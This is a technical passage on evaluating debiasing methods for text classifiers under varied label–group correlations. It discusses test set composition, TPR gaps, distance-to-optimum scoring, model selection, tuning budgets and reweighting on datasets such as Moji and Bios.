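The F-score for a class combines the share of its examples that the model labels correctly with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Subramanian and colleagues average it over the two classes, and on balanced data this average is usually close to accuracy. They measure the gap by averaging the differences between demographic groups in true positive rate and true negative rate. Because there are only two classes, this equals the true positive rate gap averaged over happy and sad.

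As the correlation increases, the gap grows in all three studies, but accuracy rises by eight points in one and falls by four in the others. Subramanian et al. and Shao et al. both state that their test sets were balanced. Han et al., who also used a balanced test set, report 72.5% accuracy and a gap of 0.39 at a ratio of 0.8, which fits the pattern of falling accuracy.

A test set with the same skew as the training set would explain the rise. Ravfogel and colleagues do not state the composition of their test set. They describe "the dataset" as having 50,000 tweets for each sentiment and each race, and they vary how sentiment is paired with race without distinguishing training tweets from test tweets. Their limitations discussion says the method assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

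The code, published as *nullspace projection*, includes instructions for rerunning the experiment but no description of the test set. The script that runs the sweep, *run_deepmoji_debiasing.sh*, divides the tweets into training, development and test sets once, then passes each ratio to the component that reads the data. If that component resamples all three sets, the test sets will be skewed, but the script alone doesn't show whether it does.

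The published numbers are a further check. If both classes have the same TPR gap in the direction of the stereotype, moving from a balanced test set to one at ratio *p* raises accuracy by (*p* − 0.5) times the gap. At a ratio of 0.8, Shao and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.72 and a gap of 0.40, so their accuracy on a test set at that ratio would be 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.80 at a ratio of 0.7 and 0.77 at 0.6. Ravfogel and colleagues report 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78 at these three ratios.

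The match makes a skewed test set the most likely explanation, but this is still an inference, and it doesn't fit easily with Shao and colleagues' statement that they used the 2020 code for their experimental settings. If the explanation is right, either they changed the test data or the released code differs from the version that produced the 2020 results. The same uncertainty affects the accuracies that the three papers report for INLP.

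The test set probably does not explain why Ravfogel and colleagues' gaps are 0.05 to 0.07 larger than those of Shao and colleagues. The difference already appears at a ratio of 0.5, where a test set that followed the training data would also be balanced. Training size could contribute, since Shao and colleagues mention 10,000 training tweets in one place and 100,000 in another. The way each study combined the gaps of the two classes into one number could also contribute.

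The illustration also has no gap at 0.5, whereas every study finds one of at least 0.13. Label and dialect are not associated at 0.5, so their association cannot cause this gap. Researchers running a sweep should therefore report the gap at 0.5 and treat the increase over it as the effect of the correlation.

### Why accuracy depends on the test mix and the TPR gap does not

A model's accuracy is the average of its TPRs in the separate cells, weighted by how much of the test set each cell makes up:

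accuracy = Σ P_test(*y*, *z*) × TPR(*y*, *z*)

Doubling the number of happy SAE tweets in the test set gives their TPR more weight in overall accuracy but does not change the TPR itself, which is the share of those tweets that the classifier labels happy. The TPR gap is the difference between two such shares, so for a fixed classifier it does not depend on the mix of labels and dialects in the test set.

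This holds only if the examples within each cell keep the same distribution. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study this kind of change in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. In their opening example, a hospital trains a model to predict a disease on data from 2019. By 2023 the disease has become more common in one demographic group, but the features of patients with the disease are distributed as before, and so are the features of patients without it. They prove that equalized odds, equal opportunity and any other criterion that depends only on predictions given the true label and the group carry over from the old data to the new.

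Demographic parity does not carry over. The share of a group that the model labels happy is

π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

where π is the share of that group's tweets that really are happy and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of its sad tweets that the model calls happy. A useful classifier has a higher TPR than FPR, so it labels more of a group happy when more of the group is happy.

Predictive parity, which requires "happy" predictions to be right equally often in both groups, also changes with the test set. The table shows results for the illustrative classifier trained at 0.8 on three test sets.

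| Measure | Test ratio 0.2 | Test ratio 0.5 | Test ratio 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TPR gap | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Difference between dialects in share labelled happy | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| "Happy" predictions that are right, AAE | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| "Happy" predictions that are right, SAE | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

A prediction of "happy" is more reliable for SAE tweets on the balanced test set, but more reliable for AAE tweets on the test set at 0.8. A study that measured predictive parity could therefore change which group appears worse off just by resampling the test set.

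Asiaee and Aryan also show that a classifier generally cannot satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of base rates. The exceptions are when its predictions carry no information about the label, or when the base rates happen to change in proportions that exactly offset each other. In their simulations, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 at every size of shift, while the demographic-parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2.

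They found the same drift in Adult, a dataset of census records with income as the label. They resampled the test records to change the share of high earners in each of two groups, but kept the classifier the same. Its demographic parity gap was 0.149 when those shares were 20% and 25%, 0.189 at 15% and 40%, and 0.216 at 8% and 45%.

Random sampling from one pool satisfies the condition about cells in a correlation sweep, but an experimenter can still break it while trying to balance a test set. For example, adding tweets from another year to a scarce cell would change its topics, and a stricter dialect threshold would remove its ambiguous tweets. The TPR could then change for reasons unrelated to the cell's share.

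The classifier must also stay the same. Adjusting the cut-off for each test set produces a different classifier each time, which can change the TPR gap. The composition of the development set can also change the gap, because it influences which model the experimenter selects.

Changing the test set's ratio affects the precision of the measured gap, even when the expected gap stays the same. A balanced Moji test set has 2,000 tweets in each cell, which gives the gap of 0.57 in the illustration a standard error of about 0.012. With the same number of tweets at a ratio of 0.8, only 800 would be happy SAE tweets, and the standard error would be about 0.018. A fixed test set also means that every model is tested on the same tweets, so differences between training ratios do not include random variation from drawing a new test sample.

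### A balanced test set

When all cells are equal in size, accuracy is the plain average of the cell TPRs, and a classifier gains no accuracy by using dialect as a shortcut. A balanced test set is therefore the best default for testing whether a method has reduced a classifier's reliance on the group. It is less suited to predicting accuracy in use, since few real populations have equal cells.

Balancing the Bios test set would discard most of its data. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, it contains about 34 female rappers. Cutting all 56 combinations of occupation and gender to that size would leave about 1,900 of the 99,000 biographies.

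The experimenter can avoid this loss by keeping the whole test set, calculating the TPR in each cell and averaging the 56 results with equal weight. The expected result is the same as on a balanced test set, and the larger cells give more precise estimates. Estimates from the small cells remain noisy. In a cell with 34 biographies, a TPR of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08.

A balanced test set also puts the untreated classifier at a disadvantage, regardless of the quality of its features. It was trained on data in which 80% of AAE tweets are happy, but only 50% are happy in the test set. In Han and colleagues' results at that training ratio, all eight debiasing methods had higher accuracy than the untreated classifier, by 0.7 to 3.5 points. Part of this gain may come from undoing the mismatch between training and test data, so the results don't establish that fairness improves accuracy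 in general.

*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses a closely related mistake. In its example, a medical model is used in a region where a minority group makes up 30% of patients but only 10% of the training data. A fairness constraint may raise accuracy in that region because it happens to give the minority more weight. The paper recommends comparing fairness methods with a baseline that already corrects the group shares, so that any remaining difference in accuracy comes from the fairness method.

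They propose a partial correction, because reweighting the training data all the way to the target shares removes the mismatch but makes the model depend heavily on a few minority examples. They prove an upper bound on the resulting error and show that the weight that minimises it lies between the group's share of the training data and its share of the target population. The smaller the minority sample, the closer the best weight is to the training share. In practice, they choose the weight by cross-validation.

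Their proof covers changes in a group's overall share. A Moji sweep keeps each dialect at 50% and changes the correlation between dialect and sentiment, so the theorem does not apply directly, but the same confusion arises.

Bayes' rule gives a suitable baseline for a classifier that outputs probabilities. Correcting from a training ratio of 0.8 to a balanced test set means subtracting 1.39 from the log-odds of "happy" for every AAE tweet and adding 1.39 for every SAE tweet. If the skew had pushed the odds for an ambiguous AAE tweet to two to one in favor of "happy", the correction changes them to two to one in favor of "sad", which is right for a balanced population.

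In the illustration, this correction restores accuracy to 0.76 and removes the TPR gap without retraining. It would work less well on real tweets, because it needs accurate probabilities and the dialect label of each test tweet. It also assumes that the classifier has made full use of the dialect. If the classifier had only partly detected it, subtracting the full 1.39 would overcorrect. But when group labels are available at test time, there would be little reason to use a debiasing method that could not beat this correction.

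### The natural distribution

For Bios, Han and colleagues vary the training set but keep the test set's original mix of occupations and genders. This gives a better idea of accuracy on biographies like those in the dataset. However, gender still helps predict occupation in the test set, since about nine in ten nurses are women. A classifier trained at α = 0 can therefore gain accuracy by using gender, while one that has learned the reverse association at α = 2 loses accuracy.

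Accuracy is particularly hard to interpret under joint balance, which changes the number of training examples in each occupation as well as their gender balance. Professors outnumber nurses by 6.2 to one in the original training data. The two are equal in number at α = 1, and nurses outnumber professors by more than three to one at α = 1.1, while the test set keeps the original ratio.

For a biography whose wording fits a nurse and a professor equally well, the best classifier at α = 0 gives odds of 6.2 to one on professor, while the best classifier at α = 1 gives even odds. Gender plays no part in this change of 1.83 in the log-odds, which is larger than the 1.39 that dialect contributes on Moji at 0.8.

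Han and colleagues found that accuracy did not improve as α rose from 0 to 1, then dropped sharply above 1. They attribute the drop to the unchanged test distribution. The loss of whole occupations from the training set makes the drop larger, but the change in class sizes would lower accuracy even if every cell still had examples. The drop is therefore poor evidence of how a method handles the association with gender.

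Conditional balance avoids the problem because each occupation keeps its original share in both training and test data. A study that needs joint balance can also report the average TPR over the 28 occupations. This average gives professors and rappers the same weight, so one large occupation can't dominate the score, but it does not undo the change in training.

The term "natural" also needs a definition. About 5% of the full pool of tweets are in AAE. In the condition that Subramanian and colleagues call the original distribution, 70% of tweets are positive and 18% of each class come from the Black group. They took the share of positive tweets from the data and the racial split from US census estimates. The full pool and the original distribution are both defensible approximations of some population, but the same classifier would have a different accuracy on each. A natural test set is most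 useful when the experimenter can name the population in which the classifier will be used.

### A test set that follows the training data

The remaining option is to rebuild the test set at every level to match the training set's composition. Subramanian and colleagues do this in an experiment that keeps the stereotyping ratio at 0.8 and raises the share of positive tweets from 70% to 90%. The untreated classifier's F-score falls from 0.83 to 0.80 and then 0.74, while its average gap falls from 0.38 to 0.36 and then 0.30. They warn that results at different class shares are not comparable.

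The warning is right for the F-score, which depends on how often predictions of each class are correct and therefore on the test mix. It is stricter than necessary for the gap, which has the same expected value on any mix if the tweets in each cell come from the same pool. In that case, the drop from 0.38 to 0.30 reflects a change in the classifier, apart from sampling error.

The illustration suggests a reason. As happy tweets become more common, the best classifier labels nearly every tweet happy, so its TPR for happy tweets approaches one in both dialects. At a ratio of 0.8, the gap for happy tweets shrinks from 0.37 when they make up 70% of the data to 0.10 when they make up 90%. The gap for sad tweets stays above 0.5, and when 90% of the data is happy, the classifier correctly labels only 3% of sad AAE tweets. The average of the two gaps still falls from 0.52 to 0.31, although few people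 would call the classifier at 90% fair to AAE writers.

A test set with the same correlation between class and group as the training set measures how well a model works on data that resembles its training data. Within one correlation level, it allows a fair comparison of methods for that purpose. Across levels, though, differences in accuracy combine the effects of changing the training data and changing the test data. In the illustration, accuracy rises from 0.76 to 0.84 because the change in the classifier lowers it by nine points while the change in the test set raises it by 17.

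Such a test set can also arise by accident. If someone resamples a dataset to the desired ratio and then splits it at random, the test set will be skewed too. This is a second reason to remove the test examples from the pool before resampling.

The most useful results to publish are the TPR and the number of test examples for every cell at every level. From the four TPRs on Moji, a reader can calculate accuracy for a balanced population, a skewed one or any other mix of the same kinds of tweets. If Ravfogel and colleagues had published their TPRs, anyone could recalculate the accuracies for balanced data, and the composition of their test set would matter much less. The TPRs still depend on the test labels being correct, which resampling cannot guarantee.

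## Measuring fairness and selecting models at each correlation level

Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls how strongly they act, so each method produces many candidate models at every correlation level. To choose one, the experimenter needs a fairness score, a rule for weighing it against accuracy, and a development set for measuring both. The choice of any of these can change which method looks best.

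### One score from many gaps

For two groups, *z* and *z′*, the TPR gap for class *y* is

GAP_y = |TPR(*y*, *z*) − TPR(*y*, *z′*)|

Han and colleagues combine the gaps of all *C* classes by taking their root mean square, then subtract the result from one so that higher is better:

GAP = √[(1/*C*) Σ GAP_y²]

fairness = 1 − GAP

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If 27 of the 28 occupations in Bios had a gap of 0.05 and the last had a gap of 0.50, the plain average would be 0.07 and the root mean square 0.11. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, treat both as cases of the generalised mean, [(1/*C*) Σ GAP_y^*k*]^(1/*k*). Setting *k* = 1 gives the average, *k* = 2 gives the root mean square, and as *k* grows the result approaches the largest gap, here 0.50. Han et al. ask researchers to report which version they used and why.

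Some studies define the gap as the difference in TPR between two groups, while others average how far each group's TPR lies from the average for the class. With two groups of equal size, the second measure is half the first, so a gap of 0.40 in one paper can appear as 0.20 in another.

Random error inflates the combined score because squaring makes errors in either direction positive. A classifier with a true TPR of 0.7 in all 56 cells of Bios would still show a gap of about 0.04 on the test set and 0.06 on the smaller development set, mostly because of small cells such as female rappers. The combined score also doesn't show which group is worse off. In a sweep from 0.2 to 0.8, the gap can shrink to zero and then grow in the opposite direction, so the signed gap for each class is also worth reporting.

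### Distance to the optimal point

Distance to the optimal point (DTO) combines accuracy and fairness in one number. It is the straight-line distance from a model to the point where both equal one:

DTO = √[(1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²]

Han and colleagues report that on Moji, at a ratio of 0.8, a classifier trained without debiasing reaches 72.49% accuracy and 60.79% fairness. With reweighting, which gives examples from rare combinations of class label and demographic group more influence in training, they report 75.96% accuracy and 86.18% fairness.

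Untreated: √(27.51² + 39.21²) = 47.90

Reweighting: √(24.04² + 13.82²) = 27.73

Reweighting is better on both measures here, so the choice is easy. DTO matters more when one model is fairer and another is more accurate, but it can mislead in those cases. At the same ratio, Shao and colleagues found that iterative nullspace projection (INLP) almost eliminated the TPR gap but left the classifier performing close to chance.

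| Model | Accuracy | TPR gap | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.72 | 0.40 | 48.8 |
| INLP | 0.52 | 0.01 | 48.0 |

DTO can favour a nearly useless model. A classifier that labelled every tweet happy would have an accuracy of 0.50, no gap and a DTO of 50. An untreated classifier with an accuracy of 0.72 has a worse DTO than this once its gap exceeds 0.41. The gaps measured on balanced test sets at a correlation level of 0.8 are already 0.39 to 0.40, and they would probably exceed 0.41 if the sweep continued to 0.9.

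This happens because accuracy and the gap have different scales. With two equal classes, accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, while the gap runs from 0 to 1, so a model that has learned nothing is only 0.5 from perfect accuracy. *Fair Enough* recommends normalising the two measures when their scales differ. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1 gives a DTO of 0.69 for the untreated classifier and 0.96 for INLP, which sensibly ranks the untreated classifier first.

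Some studies set the optimal point's accuracy to the best that any candidate reached, instead of to 1. This makes the problem worse. With 0.72 as the best accuracy, the untreated classifier has a distance of 0.40 and INLP only 0.20. The best accuracy also changes between correlation levels, so DTOs are comparable across a sweep only if the optimal point is fixed.

Other ways of combining accuracy and fairness can fail in the same way. Subramanian and colleagues used the harmonic mean of performance and fairness to select INLP models in one experiment. If accuracy is the performance measure, the untreated classifier in the table has a harmonic mean of 0.65 and INLP has 0.68. The simplest protection is to reject any model below a minimum accuracy before calculating a combined score, and to plot accuracy and fairness as separate curves so that readers can see a sharp drop in either.

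### Rules for choosing a model

*Fair Enough* measures how much the selection rule matters. It compares four methods on Bios, with groups defined by both gender and economic status. The methods are INLP, adversarial training, a "diverse" version that uses several adversaries trained to pick up different information, and a later variant called A-ADV. For each method, seven rules select a model on the development set. The table shows the selected models' DTOs on the test set.

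| Selection rule | INLP | Adversarial | Diverse adversarial | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness 5 points above untreated | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness 10 points above untreated | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 |
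| Highest fairness within 5 points of untreated accuracy | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness within 10 points of untreated accuracy | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 |

Every method ranks first under at least one selection rule. Selecting by accuracy alone favours models that barely differ from the untreated classifier, while selecting by fairness alone favours models that no longer classify usefully. For example, the INLP model selected by fairness alone has a fairness of 100 but an accuracy of 29.8%, about what a model would get by predicting "professor" for everyone.

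#### Accuracy floors

Selecting the model with the smallest fairness gap among those above an accuracy floor avoids both extremes, but the result depends on where the floor is set. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) sets it at 95% of the untreated model's accuracy. On Moji at a correlation of 0.8, that would be about 0.68, which rules out the near-random INLP model.

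Subramanian and colleagues instead chose the model with the lowest gap among those with an F-score at least as high as INLP's. INLP's F-score fell from 0.75 at a ratio of 0.5 to 0.62 at 0.8, so the requirement became looser as the task became harder. The looser requirement did little harm here, because the debiased models they selected at 0.8 still scored 0.73 or 0.74. In another sweep, it could let a method trade accuracy for fairness at the high ratios only. A requirement that stays the same at every ratio is easier to interpret.

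Their study also compares models selected by different rules. They tuned two versions of a loss function for rare classes to maximize performance, and a third version, which reweights by cell, to maximize fairness. Some of the third version's advantage in fairness may therefore come from how they selected it.

#### The best value of each metric

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) average each metric over three seeds, then report the best test value that any setting achieved for that metric. This avoids choosing a trade-off, but they acknowledge that it is "in favor of the models". Applying the same rule to INLP in *Fair Enough* would give an accuracy of at least 81.4% and a fairness of 100, though no single model achieved both. The model with 81.4% accuracy had a fairness of 62.4, and the one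 with a fairness of 100 had an accuracy of 29.8%. A method's score can also improve just because it has more settings to try. The results are useful as upper limits, because if a method still looks unfair under this rule, none of the settings in the search made it fair.

#### Frontiers

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate is better on accuracy or fairness without being worse on the other. Subramanian and colleagues draw frontiers for methods with a strength setting and single points for the others. When two frontiers cross, neither method is better overall, but the plot shows which one is fairer at each accuracy level.

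*Fair Enough* therefore calculates the area under each method's frontier. Diverse adversarial training has the largest area, at 44.5, against 44.0 for A-ADV, 43.6 for ordinary adversarial training and 39.8 for INLP. The half-point lead is small and has no error bar, so it is weak evidence that diverse adversarial training is better. Frontiers can include near-random models, so the partial area, which counts only the region above a chosen accuracy, suits a sweep better. Neither measure is fair to reweighting, which has no strength setting and so produces a single point instead of a curve.

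#### Comparing with the untreated model

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, select debiased models by comparing them with an untreated model. They first choose the untreated model whose accuracies in two groups are closest to the best observed for each group. Among debiased models that are more accurate than it for both groups, they take the one with the smallest accuracy gap. If there are none, they consider models that help the disadvantaged group at the other's expense. If every candidate harms both groups, they pick the one closest to the untreated model rather than the one with the smallest gap, because random guessing would also equalise accuracy.

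This rule requires a different fairness measure on Moji. In the illustration with normally distributed scores, the best classifier at a ratio of 0.8 is equally accurate in both dialects on a balanced test set but has a TPR gap of 0.57. The experimenter could still require that accuracy does not fall for either dialect, but should then choose the model with the smallest TPR gap. Applying the no-harm test to each cell would be too strict, because a classifier that ignored dialect would score 76% in every cell and so do worse in those where the stereotype had raised accuracy.

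### The development set

Moji's development set, like its test set, has equal numbers of examples for each of the four combinations of class label and demographic group, whatever the ratio in the training data. Tuning a method on the development set therefore uses information about the target distribution that the training data do not contain.

The method that corrects the odds of "happy" by a fixed factor for each dialect will look equally good throughout the sweep if the experimenter retunes the factor on balanced data at every level. It will look that way only because the development set provides the right correction each time, so the factor always matches the skew, from 1 at a ratio of 0.5 to 9 at 0.9.

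The untreated classifier also benefits from the balanced development tweets, which help determine when its training stops. Han and colleagues end training when results on the development set have not improved for five epochs (passes through the training data). *Fair Enough* compares two versions of one untreated Bios model, saved after five and nine epochs. For paralegals, the earlier version was fairer across gender and economic status but much less accurate. For DJs, the earlier version had the higher TPR overall but was biased on both attributes, while the later one was biased mainly on gender.

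A development set with the same skew as the training set creates the opposite problem. In the illustration at 0.8, selecting by accuracy on skewed data would keep the untreated classifier. Even requiring only 95% of the untreated classifier's accuracy would rule out the classifier that ignores dialect, although it is more accurate on balanced data. As with a test set, averaging the cell TPRs with equal weight solves this, provided that the development set has group labels and enough examples in each cell.

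Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested how much the tuning distribution affects seven debiasing methods and an untreated model. One of their tasks was to predict whether people in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, have blond hair. Blond men make up only 0.86% of the training images. For each method they trained nine models, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They then selected among the nine using

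Acc(*k*) = Σ *p_g*^*k* Acc_*g* / Σ *p_g*^*k*

where *p_g* is the share of the data in cell *g* and Acc_*g* is the accuracy in that cell. Setting *k* = 1 reproduces the training mix, *k* = 0 weights the cells equally and *k* = −1 favours the rare ones. The weight on blond men is under 1% at *k* = 1, 25% at *k* = 0 and roughly 90% at *k* = −1. Shrestha and colleagues tried seven values from −1 to 2.

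They concluded that the algorithms are "highly sensitive to the choice of tuning set". Accuracy for blond men varied most for three methods: reweighting by cell, group DRO (which concentrates on the cell with the highest loss) and RUBi (which gives more weight to examples whose class the group alone does not predict). These were also among the methods that helped most when tuned with equal weights, raising average cell accuracy from 80.3% for the untreated model to 87.4%, 88.5% and 87.2% respectively. LNL and IRMv1, which varied least, scored 79.2% and 79.8%, so their stability was of little use. Another method, Learning From Failure, reached 86% on the rarest cell with its published setting but did badly on the others. Retuning for average cell accuracy changed that setting from 0.7 to 0.1 and gave 77.8%. Each CelebA model was a single run, so some of the variation may be chance.

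Shrestha and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that developers have access to the test distribution during tuning. This objection is weaker when the aim is equal TPRs, because developers choose that target and can measure it on any development set with group labels, but it fully applies to developers who lack those labels. A sweep can cover both situations by selecting models twice, once with equal cell weights and once by plain accuracy on data with the same skew as the training set.

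### Tuning and search budgets

Retuning a method at every correlation level shows how well it can perform when adjusted to the data at hand, while tuning it only once shows whether it still works after the correlation has changed unnoticed. Han and colleagues do not say whether they repeated their searches at each ratio. They qualify their finding that most methods are robust to stereotyping by adding "using the proposed model selection approach".

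It is best to retune at each ratio for the main curve, then add a second curve that keeps the setting chosen at 0.8, which needs no further search. If the best strength found by retuning rises steadily with the ratio, the method's stability depends on tuning.

The number of hyperparameter settings tried often differs between methods. Han and colleagues tried 60 for adversarial training, another 60 for the diversity hyperparameter of its variant, and 40 for each of three methods that equalise losses between groups. They did not tune reweighting or downsampling, which have no extra hyperparameters, and fixed INLP at 300 linear classifiers.

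Trying more settings makes it more likely that the experimenter will find a better one, but also that the selected run scored well partly by luck. The fairness of adversarial training on Moji had a standard deviation of 1.75 points between runs. If an experimenter ran 60 equally good settings once each, the best would look about four points fairer than the average by chance alone. Retraining the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this advantage.

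Methods without a strength setting can still use a search budget, because ordinary training choices affect fairness. In their image experiments, Tan and colleagues found that the optimiser and learning rate had a clear effect, and that many debiasing methods did not reliably beat a well-tuned untreated model. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran seven methods on tabular data with different learning rates, batch sizes and network designs. An earlier benchmark with a single configuration had ranked HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence on the group, best. On the Adult dataset, two other methods matched or beat it under other configurations. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the previously strong methods failed to converge, while two previously unremarkable adversarial methods gave good fairness scores. After a full search,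 several methods were competitive on almost every dataset.

Good settings may not carry over to new data either. In *FairGridSearch*, Ma (2024) automated the search over model types, thresholds and debiasing methods, and found that the effects of model type and threshold differed across three tabular datasets.

Debiasing methods can use different amounts of computing time for the same number of trials. On KDDCensus, a census dataset used by Ganesh and colleagues, a training run took 6 minutes 45 seconds without debiasing and about 10 minutes with HSIC. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* equalises computation instead of the number of trials. Either choice is defensible if the study reports the budget and gives the same budget to the model trained without debiasing.

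### Seeds and error bars

At a ratio of 0.8 on Moji, five of Han and colleagues' methods have DTOs between 26.34 and 26.79, averaged over five runs. One of them is adversarial training. If its accuracy and fairness vary independently, its DTO has a standard deviation of about one point across runs. The standard error of its five-run average is then about 0.45, as large as the range across all five methods, so their order means little.

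DTO can also hide instability when researchers calculate it from average accuracy and average fairness, as *Fair Enough* does. If half of a method's runs produced Shao and colleagues' untreated model and half produced the near-random INLP model, the average accuracy would be 0.62 and the average gap 0.205. These give a DTO of 43.2, which is better than either model's score of 48.8 or 48.0. Calculating DTO for each run and then averaging avoids this problem.

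Reddy and colleagues found that some methods vary more between seeds than others, so each method needs its own error bars. If all methods use the same training sample for a given seed, the experimenter can compare them within each seed and average the differences, which removes the variation they have in common.

Models with similar scores can still make different decisions about individuals. Ganesh and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy on the Adult dataset and measured the share of people whose predicted income class changed from one model to another. The share was 17% without debiasing and between 28% and 47% with the seven debiasing methods.

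### Summarising a sweep

Plotting accuracy and the TPR gap separately against the ratio, with error bars, shows most of what a reader needs. Single-number summaries are useful for comparing many methods, but each has a weakness.

The slope measures how quickly the gap grows. In Shao and colleagues' results, the untreated classifier's gap rises by about 0.09 for each 0.1 increase in the ratio. INLP's gap grows from 0.12 to 0.19 to 0.26 over the first three ratios, then drops to 0.01 at the fourth, where its accuracy collapses. A straight line through all four points slopes downwards, which wrongly suggests that the method becomes fairer as the correlation strengthens. A slope should therefore cover only the levels where accuracy stays above the floor. It should also start at 0.5, the balanced ratio, because an absolute gap that grows in both directions from there can have an average slope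 of zero.

Results at the worst correlation level are harder to distort, provided the study also reports accuracy. INLP's gap is largest at 0.7 and its accuracy is lowest at 0.8, so reporting only one level would miss either the largest gap or the lowest accuracy. The worst result also depends on the range of levels tested, so methods are comparable only if they were tested at the same levels.

Changes of rank between correlation levels matter most to someone choosing a method, but only when the differences exceed the variation between seeds. Averaging over levels hides these changes, much as averaging over datasets hid HSIC's weaker results on two small datasets in the benchmark that Ganesh and colleagues re-examined. In Subramanian and colleagues' sweep, for example, the fairness of their rare-class loss with an added adversary falls from 0.89 at a ratio of 0.7 to 0.72 at 0.8, while that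 of diverse adversarial training falls only from 0.78 to 0.76. Someone choosing by fairness would therefore pick the first method if the benchmark were built at 0.7 but the second if it were built at 0.8.

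## How rebalancing and loss-equalising methods respond

A classifier trained on skewed data makes more errors in the rare cells partly because those cells contribute little to the average loss. Rebalancing methods raise the rare cells' contribution to a fixed level before training starts. Loss-equalising methods keep adjusting the contribution during training until the groups have similar losses.

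### Balancing the cells before training

Downsampling deletes random examples of the larger group in each class until the groups are equal in size. On Moji at a ratio of 0.8, it cuts each of the two larger class-group subsets from 40,000 tweets to 10,000, leaving 40,000 of the original 100,000 tweets.

Reweighting keeps every tweet and multiplies its loss by a weight that is inversely proportional to the size of its cell:

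w(y, z) = 1 / [*CG* P(y, z)]

Here *C* is the number of classes and *G* the number of groups, and dividing by *CG* makes the average weight one. At 0.8, a happy AAE tweet has a weight of 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625 and a happy SAE tweet 1/(4 × 0.1) = 2.5. Each cell then has a total weight of 25,000.

These weights cancel the effect of the skew on the best possible classifier. Training on a weighted loss adds the log of the weight ratio to the log-odds that the classifier learns. For an AAE tweet at 0.8, the part that comes from dialect becomes

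log(0.40/0.10) + log(0.625/2.5) = 1.39 − 1.39 = 0

The sum is zero at every ratio. The part that comes from wording stays the same, because reweighting gives all tweets in a cell the same weight. Correcting the odds after training has the same effect but requires the dialect of each test tweet, whereas reweighting needs dialect labels only for training.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn ran a demanding test of this, using a network that has a separate branch for each dialect and takes the dialect label as an input. On Moji at 0.8, without reweighting, the network had an accuracy of 64.8% and a TPR gap of 0.65, close to the 67% and 0.57 of the illustrative classifier that reads dialect perfectly. With reweighting, it reached 74.9% and a gap of 0.14. Their formula for two classes reweights only the favourable class, which would cancel half of the skew and leave a gap of about 0.30 in the illustration.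 The measured gap is closer to what we would expect if all four combinations of class and dialect were reweighted.

#### The cost of small cells

Asiaee and Aryan prove an error bound in which the noise from heavily weighted examples grows with the sum of the squared weights, once the weights are scaled to sum to one. The inverse of that sum is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative. For 100,000 tweets split equally between the classes, the effective sample size is 4*p*(1 − *p*) × 100,000.

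| Ratio | Weight in common cells | Weight in rare cells | Tweets left after downsampling | Effective size with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 80,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 60,000 | 84,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 64,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 5 | 20,000 | 36,000 |

Reweighting therefore makes better use of the data than downsampling at every skewed ratio, but both leave enough tweets here. That changes when the classes are also unequal. If 90% of tweets are happy and the ratio is 0.9, the effective size falls to about 13,000. With 95% and 0.95, it falls to about 3,600.

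Asiaee and Aryan tested an extreme case, training income classifiers on 500 records from the Adult dataset, of which 1% were women, and testing them on equal numbers of women and men. Weighting the women to count for half of the total gave an accuracy of 81.3% (standard deviation 2.2 points over 20 runs), compared with 82.1% (standard deviation 0.6) without weights. Asiaee and Aryan's partial correction reached 82.3%. Under full weighting, the five women carried so much weight that the effective sample size was only about 20. These weights balance groups rather than label–group cells, but upweighting a cell with five examples reduces the effective sample size in the same way.

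### Adjusting the balance during training

#### FairBatch

Neural networks train on small batches of examples. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, change how often each cell appears in those batches. Training starts with the original proportions. After each epoch, the algorithm compares the losses of the two groups within each class, finds the class with the largest difference, and moves a small share of the batch towards the group with the higher loss. If λ is the share of happy SAE tweets in a batch and *L* is the average loss in a cell, the update for the happy class is

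λ ← λ + α sign(*L*(happy, SAE) − *L*(happy, AAE))

The share of happy AAE tweets falls by the same amount, so the class sizes do not change. (The sentence after the formula in the paper reverses the update by mistake, so programmers should follow the formula.) On Moji at 0.8, λ starts at 0.10. With a step of 0.01, the happy class would reach equal shares after 15 updates, and both classes would take 30 because FairBatch adjusts one class at a time. If happy SAE tweets still have the higher loss at equal shares, FairBatch keeps raising their share.

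#### Two equal-opportunity penalties

Shen and colleagues leave the batches alone and add a penalty to the loss. Their within-class version compares each cell with the average for its class:

*L* + λ Σ |*L*(y, z) − *L*(y)|

The global version compares each cell with the overall average:

*L* + λ Σ |*L*(y, z) − *L*|

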